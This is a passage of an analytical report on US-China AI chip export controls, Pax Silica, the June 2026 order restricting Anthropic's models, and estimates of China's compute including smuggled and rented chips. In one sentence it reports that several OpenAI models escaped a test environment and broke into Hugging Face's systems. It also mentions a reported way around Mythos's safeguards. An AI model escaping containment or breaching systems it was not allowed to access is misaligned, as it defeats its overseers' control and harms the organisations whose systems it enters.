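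China had become less willing to buy by then. Its internet regulator summoned Nvidia at the end of July to explain alleged security flaws in the H20, and officials discouraged companies from ordering the chip. In September they reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. Later guidance reportedly required new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips.

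In December 2025 President Trump went further and allowed sales of the much stronger H200, with the US government receiving 25% of the revenue. Chinese customs reportedly held up deliveries in January 2026, before Beijing let some large companies buy limited numbers. In November 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the H200 was still the best chip China could buy with a licence, and that there had been a "paucity of orders", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thought China was trying to build its own chip industry and was "probably many years behind".

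Bessent has an interest in making the licences look harmless, but the Chinese restrictions support his account. They also make the American controls harder to evaluate. If Nvidia's sales to China fall because Beijing tells companies not to buy, the fall isn't an effect of American policy, even though American policy may have led Beijing to seek independence. Both governments have restricted the same trade at different times and for different reasons.

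The reversals also weaken Washington's case to its allies. A Dutch or Japanese minister who restricts equipment sales at Washington's request has to explain why an American company may sell China a stronger chip than it could a year earlier.

### Rare earths in return

China's position in rare earths lets it use export controls without a coalition. On 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced steep new tariffs, Beijing began requiring licences to export seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. The timing suggests the licensing rule was mainly a response to the tariffs, although China had already restricted other minerals after American chip rules.

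The United States and China agreed to a trade truce in May. Washington soon accused Beijing of approving the licences too slowly and stopped American companies from selling chip-design software to China. By early July the sales had resumed and China had promised to approve licences faster.

A larger exchange followed in the autumn. On 29 September the Commerce Department extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any business they owned by 50% or more. Ten days later China announced controls on five more rare earths. It also claimed authority over some products made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value, much as the United States claims authority over foreign chips made with American technology. Rare-earth exports for making advanced chips would need case-by-case approval. Trump and President Xi Jinping met in South Korea on 30 October, and each side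 suspended its new rule for a year.

China won that concession in three weeks, while the American chip controls have not persuaded China to change any major policy in four years. The comparison is partly unfair because the two governments had different aims. China wanted a restriction lifted, so its own restriction was more useful if it could be removed quickly. The October 2022 controls are meant to deny China computing power, which works only if they stay in place. Washington therefore weakened that denial when it gave up the H20 restriction in return for magnets.

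China's controls also encouraged others to replace its supply. In July 2025 the US Defense Department became a shareholder in MP Materials, the main American rare-earth producer, and guaranteed it a minimum price. But China's share of refining has fallen slowly, according to International Energy Agency figures.

### What the Pax Silica texts contain

Pax Silica grew partly from the search for alternatives to Chinese minerals. The *Pax Silica Declaration* of December 2025 covers everything from refining and energy to chips and frontier models. Its signatories say they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across all these technologies, but the text doesn't define a trusted partner. It encourages joint investment and "complementary actions as appropriate" against overcapacity and dumping, but doesn't name China, the country usually accused of both.

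Pax Silica had grown from seven signatories to 25 by August 2026. Argentina, Germany and the Netherlands were among those that joined in June, according to IANS's *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026). The Dutch decision was the most important for chips, because ASML is based in the Netherlands and the government had earlier declined to sign. Taiwan takes part but has not signed. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists Kazakhstan among the members. Kazakhstan also signed the founding agreement of China's World AI Cooperation Organization, so a country can evidently belong to both groups.

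The San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026 is more specific. According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), the ten signatories intend to protect two kinds of asset. Sensitive technologies include goods, software, knowledge and manufacturing methods that would give a hostile country a significant military, intelligence or economic advantage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, energy networks, communications and the digital systems that manage them. The declaration also calls for stronger enforcement of each country's protective policies.

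Its five proposed working groups cover:

- policies that favour innovation
- the use of AI across the economy
- cooperation on supply chains
- "safe harbours" and hubs for supply-chain security
- the security and resilience of AI itself

Radar Digital notes that any trade restriction would need a later decision by the governments, so the main result for now is a common description of what to protect. This description would help the ten governments write similar controls but doesn't commit them to write any.

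Japan and South Korea, which are home to equipment and memory makers, signed, but Taiwan and all the EU countries, including the Netherlands, did not. The only Pax Silica text that focuses on protecting technology therefore lacks the home governments of ASML and TSMC, the two companies with the strongest positions in the chip supply chain. India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates all signed. The diffusion rule had put these five in its middle tier, and they seem readier to cooperate as partners than they were as second-tier customers.

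### Empty shell or best available forum

Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, lists the usual criticisms: the initiative is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and it leaves out Canada and Mexico. He also finds few tangible results. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent. The department also offered up to $50 million for a cargo-verification system, starting in Panama, although the programme's public listing gave its total funding as $0, which may be a clerical matter. By mid-November there was no sign that the system had begun to operate.

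Local opposition has complicated another project. On the weekend of the San Francisco signing, tens of thousands of people in the Philippines protested against a planned Pax Silica technology hub the size of about 3,000 football fields, according to Maxwell (2026), in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest*.

The Atlantic Council adds that the members depend on minerals from countries outside the group and have no joint plan for training workers. Members get a "concierge" service to help them buy American AI, but their companies apparently can't join the consortia that sell it, so a country might reasonably question what it gains beyond the right to buy.

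Bean still considers Pax Silica the best-placed group for the purpose. It lets Washington make a separate agreement with each country based on its strengths, such as minerals or memory chips. Investors linked to the planned fund include Japan's SoftBank, Singapore's Temasek and Abu Dhabi's Mubadala. The cargo system could also help customs officers spot diverted chips. The Atlantic Council sees an advantage in having one initiative cover the whole supply chain, because earlier groups treated the same country as a favoured partner for minerals and a second-rate one for chips.

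Both views are reasonable, since they answer different questions. Pax Silica is probably the best available forum, but mainly because CoCom no longer exists and Russia can block changes to Wassenaar's lists. Its lack of a treaty isn't a decisive weakness, because CoCom had none either, though CoCom did have common lists and a veto over exceptions. Pax Silica would have changed its members' behaviour if its new working groups produced a common list of goods and the members changed their licensing rules to match. So far it has produced texts, a larger membership and a few small programmes.

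Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, calls the declaration's ten signatories an "exclusive small circle" and predicts that excluding China will raise costs and slow innovation. Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* (2026) reports the Israeli view that countries can keep their technological independence only by working together. Neither government has offered much evidence, and the declaration is too recent for its effects to be known.

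### The order on Anthropic's models

In April 2026, Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* argued that developers and smugglers would eventually get around any single point of control. It suggested that the United States and its partners also control access to finished AI models. Two months later, the United States imposed such controls without its partners.

On Friday 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5, the company's strongest public model, or Mythos 5, a more specialised model available only to approved organisations. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including some Anthropic employees (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it shut both models down for everyone, including Americans. Businesses that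 had built the models into their work lost access mid-task.

The government never published the letter, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Tech Policy Press describes three competing accounts of why officials acted. In the first, another company alarmed officials by reporting a way around Mythos's safeguards. In the second, Anthropic called the episode a narrow misunderstanding and said other models could do the same things. The third, a later report from a single source, suggested that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy it.

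A second letter, on 26 June, exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the Mythos requirement. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable returned on 1 July with tighter safeguards. Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

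An export control had caused a frontier developer to change its safeguards in less than three weeks, which no voluntary code has done so clearly. But officials published no criteria, and nobody outside the government and the company can judge whether the changes reduced a serious risk. The control was also extremely blunt, since it cut off people defending hospitals and banks along with any attackers.

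Allied governments mainly noticed that they had received no warning and no exemption. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, said European governments couldn't build on models that might be switched off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the episode with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and could still deny it in a crisis, so Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite its alliance with Washington. Few countries could afford the same response in AI, because training a frontier model costs so much. The paper recommends cheaper protection, including negotiated guarantees of access, shared regional computing and open-weight models that a country can run on its own hardware.

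CEPA, a Washington think tank, reported that European and Asian customers were looking for less erratic suppliers. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that some countries may turn to Chinese AI. These predictions are plausible, but neither source gives figures on how many customers left. China could also restrict its companies' future models, and it has less reason to release them openly if they become more dangerous.

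Graylin and Rosenwasser point out that this was the first American export control on an AI model rather than on chips. They argue that such controls can't stop frontier AI from spreading and that the United States should regulate AI better at home. American controls on encryption software in the 1990s support the first part of their argument. Programmers shared the code freely, and the government had abandoned most of the restrictions by 2000. A closed model runs on the company's own computers and the company can turn it off, so it is easier to control than an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

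### One week in November 2026

The ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration on Sunday 15 November. On Monday the Commerce Department issued a 132-page rule on AI chips. On Thursday Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

The new rule targets Chinese companies that rent American chips abroad instead of importing them. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that chip exporters and data centres must check who directly or indirectly owns their customers. The rule also requires licences to sell advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the Commerce Department considers more likely than other countries to be transit points for diversion. Companies with sales under way have 90 days to get a licence, until about mid-February 2027. The department took no public comments beforehand.

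The rule therefore treated Singapore as a diversion risk on Monday, one day after the coalition had counted it as a founding partner in protecting technology. The two positions aren't strictly contradictory, because the declaration calls for stronger enforcement and Singapore is a major trading hub. But the order of events shows that the power to restrict lies with the government that issued the binding rule, which applied to one of the coalition's own members. The coalition itself produced principles and working groups.

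China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" the next day and promised to take necessary measures, according to Xinhua's *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion'* (2026). The presidents still met for an hour on Thursday, their third meeting of the year, and both were friendly in public. They left the disputes over AI chips unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, so it will expire before the 90 days end unless they extend it.

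Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a person taking part. When Xi visited Washington in September, the two governments had already agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

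### Whether chip controls hinder talks on safety

There is some evidence that the controls have crowded out discussion of safety. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, from May 2026, reports that chip controls had been the main focus of AI negotiations between the two countries for most of the previous year. Official talks on safety had largely stalled, though academics and companies kept talking. The author, who took part in some of these unofficial meetings, found that Chinese officials and businesspeople who discuss AI safety are concerned mostly with practical matters, including American chip restrictions.

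But the controls have not prevented agreements. American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in May 2024, nineteen months after the chip controls began. That November, President Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States tightened the controls again two weeks later. The incident channel came after almost four years of controls, and the presidents reached their understanding on military AI three days after the latest rule.

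These agreements also require little of either government. Neither has shown any wish to let a machine start a war, and a channel for incidents doesn't limit what anyone builds. As Downs and colleagues would predict, rivals can agree on shallow rules even during a bitter trade dispute. The controls may have prevented a deeper agreement, such as joint limits on the most dangerous models, but nobody knows whether the two governments would have wanted one if there had been no controls.

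The opposite claim, that controls led China to negotiate, has even less support. A Tech Policy Press article on the contest over AI models argues that a dialogue on AI governance gives both countries a way out of an escalating conflict, which may be why they agreed to talk. Another possible explanation is fear of AI accidents. In July 2026 several OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. After seeing this, both governments would have wanted a way to contact each other about AI accidents, whatever their chip policies. Washington has traded chips for magnets, but there is no public record of China accepting a safety measure in return for chips.

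The other cases have the same difficulty, because several things changed at once. The H20 reversal came during negotiations over tariffs, magnets and design software, and the rule of 16 November followed reports that some of the chips in $12 billion of deals between Nvidia and a company called Megaspeed may have gone to China. The best-known cases are also the most dramatic, and there may be no record of times when an ally quietly refused an American request or China quietly decided against retaliating.

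The dispute over the November rule could provide better evidence. If China refuses to use the incident channel and gives the rule as its reason, the controls will clearly have harmed safety. If the two governments use the channel during an accident while still fighting over chips, that would be good evidence that they can keep the two issues separate.

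## Counting chips: how much computing power export controls have denied China

Around the start of 2026, Chinese developers had access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents of compute, roughly a seventh of the world's total. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, gives a range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. The range is wide because nobody publishes figures for smuggled chips or chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

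An H100-equivalent compares a chip's peak speed with that of Nvidia's H100, usually in 8-bit operations per second. The H20, which Nvidia designed to satisfy American limits, has about 15% of the H100's speed, so 100 of them count as 15. In this unit, the account has four terms:

compute available to Chinese developers = legal imports + diverted chips + domestic chips + capacity rented abroad

| Source | Central estimate | Range | Main evidence |
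|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Sellers' financial reports |
| Diverted chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | Indictments, press investigations and a statistical model |
| Domestic chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | Company reports and analysts' estimates |
| Capacity rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | Known foreign data centres and a statistical model |

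Other published shares are lower mainly because they omit some of these terms. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which excludes smuggled and rented chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records and domestic production that about 10% of the compute added since 2022 ended up in China and 72% in the United States. Adding rented capacity brings China's share close to ChinaTalk's 14%.

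A second ChinaTalk article works from the compute that China's AI industry seems to need and also arrives at about 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, since the second method involves even more guesswork. A reader of the first article pointed to a speech in which a Chinese official put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. That would be 1.6 million H100-equivalents if the official was counting 16-bit operations, or 0.8 million if 8-bit. ChinaTalk's three terms for chips inside China add up to 1.8 million, so the official figure is compatible with the estimate only if it counts 16-bit operations.

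### Legal imports

Legal imports are the best-documented part of the count, because Nvidia and AMD publish accounts and designed most of the chips specifically for China. ChinaTalk counts about 198,000 A100s imported before the October 2022 controls, then 121,000 A800s, 116,000 H800s and 1.5 million H20s, plus a small number of AMD chips. The H20s make up three-quarters of the chips but less than half of the computing power.

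The H20 purchases give an idea of how much computing power a limit on chip quality denies the buyer. Chinese companies spent almost $18 billion on H20s and got about 220,000 H100-equivalents. H100s have sold for roughly $25,000 to $44,000 each, so the same money could have bought 410,000 to 720,000 of them. By that comparison, the limit denied the buyers about half to two-thirds of the compute they could have had. But the H20 has unusually fast memory and, according to ChinaTalk, is arguably better than the H100 for running finished models. The limit may therefore have greatly reduced China's training capacity while barely reducing its capacity to serve users.

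ChinaTalk's total leaves out the stronger H200. *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026) reported the first shipments in August. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter it reported in November, then stopped shipping them, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026). At the H100 prices above, that is 55,000 to 96,000 chips, each equal to about one H100-equivalent, which would raise the legal total by 12–21%. The sales were small compared with Nvidia's data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion in the same quarter.

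### Diverted chips

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so researchers work from customs records, court cases and reports on the black market.

| Evidence | Period | Estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese and Malaysian customs records | 2024–2025 | A gap of $3.2 billion | Covers one country, and records can differ for innocent reasons |
| Indictments and press investigations | To end of 2025 | Nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents | Mostly unproven, and misses undetected cases |
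| CNAS model | 2024 | 140,000 chips | Extrapolates from a few known cases |
| ChinaTalk model | 2024–2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | Builds on the CNAS figure |
| Epoch AI model | To end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | Depends on a guess about detection |

Epoch AI compared Chinese and Malaysian customs records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the whole gap were AI servers, it would represent roughly 130,000 to 210,000 H100-equivalents at the prices in known smuggling cases. Customs offices classify and value goods differently, but a sixfold difference is hard to explain that way.

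Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) adds up the public allegations of chip diversion. Two cases account for nearly 90% of the total. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers, or about 141,000 H100-equivalents, although the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of them to China. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia could catalogue only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. If the remaining 50,000 were not diverted, the total would fall by more than a third.

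Epoch AI estimates total smuggling by discounting allegations that may be false or overstated, then dividing by the share of smuggling that investigators detect. Its central guess for that share is 25%, drawn partly from research on tax evasion, but its range is 10–80%, which makes the highest total eight times the lowest. Epoch AI also makes a separate estimate by multiplying the number of black-market sellers in China by the volume each one handles. The two methods give central estimates of 530,000 and 700,000, which Epoch AI combines into a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

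The agreement among think tanks offers limited reassurance because their estimates partly rely on the same source. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips reached China in 2024. ChinaTalk used the CNAS central figure of 140,000 for that year and added its own estimate of 312,000 for 2025. Epoch AI's black-market calculation also draws on the CNAS model. A single new case can also change an estimate substantially. ChinaTalk's figure for 2025 was 240,000 until the Supermicro indictment became public.

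C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, counted only chips named in documents from a six-month period and considers its count almost certainly too low. The combined evidence makes a total below 100,000 very unlikely but does much less to rule out a total above a million.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a US Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) quotes the statement, and NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes it as his first admission on the subject. Huang also said that Nvidia had obeyed the export rules and had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising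 Senate hearing* (2026). However, Megaspeed had blocked some of Nvidia's inspections, and Nvidia then stopped selling to it. The testimony makes the smuggling hard to dismiss as a rumour, but it doesn't show whether the number of smuggled chips is closer to 300,000 or a million.

### Capacity rented abroad

A Chinese company can use chips in Malaysia or Texas over the internet without importing anything. ChinaTalk estimates this capacity by adding up data centres abroad known to serve Chinese companies, the largest being a ByteDance and Oracle project in Johor, Malaysia. It then multiplies the total to account for any that nobody has found.

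Rented compute is the least certain of the four terms, even though the published range for smuggling is proportionally wider. Rental contracts leave almost no public trace, while smuggling can be estimated from court records, market prices and customs discrepancies. The multiplier for undiscovered rented capacity is close to a pure guess. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their compute served Chinese firms, and none gave a figure. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* notes that the rules set no cap on how much a customer could rent, even of Nvidia's newest chips.

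ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use this capacity for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. This is a weak reason, since the chips in a training run mostly exchange data with each other, and it matters little if an engineer's command takes a fifth of a second to arrive. Chinese restrictions on sending users' data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle. If rented chips are good for training, they may matter more than their share of the total suggests, because some are newer than any China can buy legally.

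The estimate also predates the American rule of November 2026 on overseas data centres. If the rule works, computing power in those centres, the largest component of the estimate, could shrink within months, whereas chips already in China will stay there until they wear out.

### Huawei's output in 2026

Huawei makes most of China's AI chips. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the company would produce 1.5 million of them that year, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. That is almost as much computing power as ChinaTalk's estimate for all the AI chips Chinese companies had made before. Nvidia would produce 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s, so Huawei's chips would provide less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's. At the upper end of Epoch AI's uncertainty range, the share is still only 6%.

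The estimate starts from memory, because Huawei can't finish a chip without it. Epoch AI adds up the sources:

| Chip | Memory | Number in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory that Chinese factories can supply | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

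Chinese firms had stockpiled about 13 million memory stacks of 16 gigabytes each, or 208 million gigabytes, before the American controls of December 2024. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of this, about 166 million gigabytes, and that one in five chips fails during packaging. Chips that Huawei had already made used about 122 million gigabytes. The remaining 45 million are enough for about 280,000 more 910Cs, which need 128 gigabytes each. Memory smuggled in 2025 had spared enough of the stockpile for another 150,000.

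The figure of 750,000 chips with slower memory is based on a press report about Huawei's plans, and Epoch AI calls its figures for smuggled memory highly speculative. But the total matches a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips.

Other Chinese companies make AI chips too. If Huawei accounts for 80% of the country's output, as Epoch AI assumes elsewhere in its model, Chinese companies would together produce about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026. But Nvidia isn't the only American supplier. Google's chip partner Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

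### Why the share could be 1% in 2028

Epoch AI also estimates that Huawei's output could be around 1% of Nvidia's in 2028 if Huawei has only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Under the same restriction, the 2026 figure would be about 0.5%, so Huawei's output would double relative to Nvidia's. The 4% figure is not comparable because it also includes stockpiled, smuggled and slower memory.

For the 2028 figure, Epoch AI uses forecasts from the research firm SemiAnalysis for CXMT, China's largest memory maker. CXMT would raise its production of high-bandwidth memory from 30,000 silicon wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. Huawei would get 75% of this memory in 2026 and 65% in 2028, as other Chinese chip designers compete for supply. A smaller company, XMC, would add a tenth of CXMT's volume. Each wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip.

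Nvidia's advantage in compute is its advantage in usable memory multiplied by its advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory:

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable high-bandwidth memory | 73 times | 11 times |
| Compute per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total compute | About 200 times | About 100 times |

In this forecast, China's growing supply cuts Nvidia's memory advantage to less than a sixth of its 2026 level. But Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte more than triples, so the gap in total computing power only halves. The least certain input on Nvidia's side is the memory in its Rubin Ultra chip. Reports range from 192 gigabytes to a terabyte, and Epoch AI assumes 256 gigabytes. If each chip has more memory than that, Nvidia could make fewer of them and the gap would narrow.

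Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese factories could supply in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. Returning to slower memory would help Huawei at lower cost, but its plans through 2029 don't include this. The 1% figure is therefore a better estimate of what Chinese memory factories can support than of what Huawei will make.

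Past forecasts are a reason for caution. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* projected that Huawei would produce 5% as much compute as Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027, under assumptions it called very aggressive. One was that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate at the time. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made that many. The Council's conclusion held up because Nvidia grew quickly and because many of Huawei's chips contained foreign parts that Huawei can't easily get again.

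### How lithography and memory limit production

Memory mainly limits the number of chips China can make, and lithography limits their quality. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, can't buy extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, so it prints the finest patterns in several passes on older machines, which takes longer and creates more chances for a defect. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process that Nvidia is adopting fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects this twofold gap to last until 2030.

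Defects also make large chips disproportionately expensive. If defects fall randomly on a wafer, the share of working chips, called the yield, is

Y = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of each piece of silicon. In Epoch AI's example, a phone chip of 137 square millimetres has a yield of 70%. With the same density of defects, a piece of 800 square millimetres, close to the largest that a lithography machine can print, has a yield of only 12%.

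This probably explains why Huawei's newest chip, the 950, counts as about half an H100, while the older 910C counts as about three-quarters. TSMC made many of the processors in the 910C, but the 950 depends much more on SMIC. Huawei reduced each of the chip's two pieces of silicon from about 665 to 400 square millimetres. At the defect density in the example, that change would raise the yield from 18% to 35%.

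SMIC still seems to have enough capacity for AI processors. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* put SMIC's advanced production at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. Making millions of Ascend processors a year would take at most 20,000 wafers a month, even after allowing for waste. High-bandwidth memory is scarcer because Chinese companies began making it in volume only recently and are about two generations behind. As the memory supply grows, the performance of each chip will become the tighter limit on China's computing power, probably by 2028.

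### Gaps in the equipment controls

Huawei hopes to get around its lithography problem by stacking one layer of processor circuits on another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It has used partial stacking in a 2026 phone chip and reports 54% more transistors in the same area. Its first stacked AI chip is due in 2030. Nvidia expects to stack denser circuits about two years earlier.

Allied controls still differ on the tools for stacking chips. Lam Research of the United States and Tokyo Electron of Japan both sell machines that etch vertical channels through thin silicon. Epoch AI finds that export controls cover Lam's machines for this step but not Tokyo Electron's. The controls do cover both companies' machines for filling the channels with metal.

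The allies' controls also share some gaps. No export control covers the main machines for bonding two wafers together, which come from EV Group in Austria, or those for bonding individual chips to a wafer, which come from Besi in the Netherlands and Applied Materials in the United States. Inspection tools for this step from the American company KLA are also uncontrolled. An agreement that only brought Japan and the Netherlands up to American standards would leave these gaps open. To close them, the governments would first have to agree that stacking matters, and they have little evidence yet that it works for large, hot AI chips.

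### Chips on paper and chips in use

Even a perfect count of chips would be only a rough guide to what developers can do with them. Peak speed doesn't account for memory, software or the links between chips, and chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Measured by memory bandwidth, Huawei's output with Chinese high-bandwidth memory would be 3.2% of Nvidia's in 2028, three times its share by peak speed. Software puts Huawei at a disadvantage. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips with help from the company's engineers, but couldn't complete the run and went back to Nvidia chips.

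Chinese companies have since made bolder claims about domestic hardware. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines one from Meituan, a delivery company that says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. If that is right, a chip that one laboratory could not make work was good enough for another within a couple of years, and counting chips would not have detected the change.

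A national total also does not show how concentrated the chips are, and concentration affects the size of the largest experiments. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia holds 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of the capacity of the largest American site.

*Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that compute should be the main measure of competition between the United States and China, but warns against counting what is easy to count instead of what matters. The warning applies most strongly to safety. At the end of 2025, xAI had about as much compute as Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought into all of China, yet the Future of Life Institute graded xAI lower on safety than two of the three Chinese developers it assessed. A chip shortage might make a developer more careful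 about what it builds or lead it to skip tests that use scarce chips, but a chip count would not show either effect.

### What China would have had without the controls

How much computing power the export controls have denied China depends on how much Chinese companies would have bought without them. The Council on Foreign Relations treats the size of the compute gap as a reason to keep the controls, but the gap could be large for other reasons.

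A simple calculation shows how much this matters. It uses ChinaTalk's world total of 20 million H100-equivalents. It assumes that the total would have been the same without controls, because shortages of memory and packaging limited production, and that every chip China didn't get went to the United States. The last column gives the capability lag, using the formula from the discussion of theory and assuming that effective compute grows 24-fold a year.

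| China's share without controls | Compute it would have had | Compute denied | Added lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 3 million | 0.2 million | 0.3 months |
| 20% | 4 million | 1.2 million | 1.7 months |
| 30% | 6 million | 3.2 million | 3.8 months |

These shares are illustrations, but some evidence suggests which is realistic. Smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the normal price, so Chinese buyers clearly wanted more than they could get legally, which makes the 15% row hard to believe. But China's six leading AI companies earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so they would have had trouble paying for 30% of the world's chips unless their other businesses or the government had covered the cost. A figure near 20% seems the most plausible, though it is only a rough guide because the uncertainty in China's actual stock is larger than the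 difference between the first two rows.

Some of the shortage comes from Beijing's own restrictions on the H200. Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales in China by April 2026, according to AI Central.

### Whether China would have lagged anyway

China's own chips were behind before the export controls of October 2022. The controls didn't cause China's reliance on Western hardware or its late start on programming tools. Nvidia had about 90% of the Chinese AI chip market, according to *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025). More than 90% of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 were trained on Western hardware. Huawei's programming tools appeared more than ten years after Nvidia's.

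Export controls removed two ways for China to cope with its weak domestic chipmaking. Chinese developers could previously buy the best foreign chips, so the quality of domestic ones hardly mattered to them. Chinese designers could also have their chips made by TSMC. In 2022, the Chinese company Biren announced a chip that was briefly the fastest in the world on paper, but restrictions on TSMC's production kept it off the market. The chip might have failed anyway because of poor software. Still, since China could design such a chip, its industry would probably have been stronger with continued access to TSMC.

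The claim that controls accelerated Chinese production is also partly right. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips spread faster as the controls tightened. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its main AI chip in 2024, and Epoch AI expects 1.5 million AI chips from it in 2026. It has overtaken Nvidia as China's largest source of new compute. Bernstein analysts expected Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market to fall from 66% in 2024 to about 8% in the coming years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Some of this shift is due to Beijing pressing companies to buy domestic chips.

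Restrictions on finished chips give Huawei customers who would have preferred Nvidia, but restrictions on lithography machines and memory prevent it from supplying all of them. Restricting only chips would therefore have helped Huawei more. Restricting only equipment and memory would have kept Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia for longer and given Huawei fewer customers to learn from.

The value of the controls depends on how long the equipment and memory limits last. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be up to a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028, and up to 20 times what Huawei makes now. If China reaches that level, the memory controls will have constrained it for about six years. That would matter greatly if the most important advances in AI come before 2030.

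## Comparing models: how far China's AI trails and why

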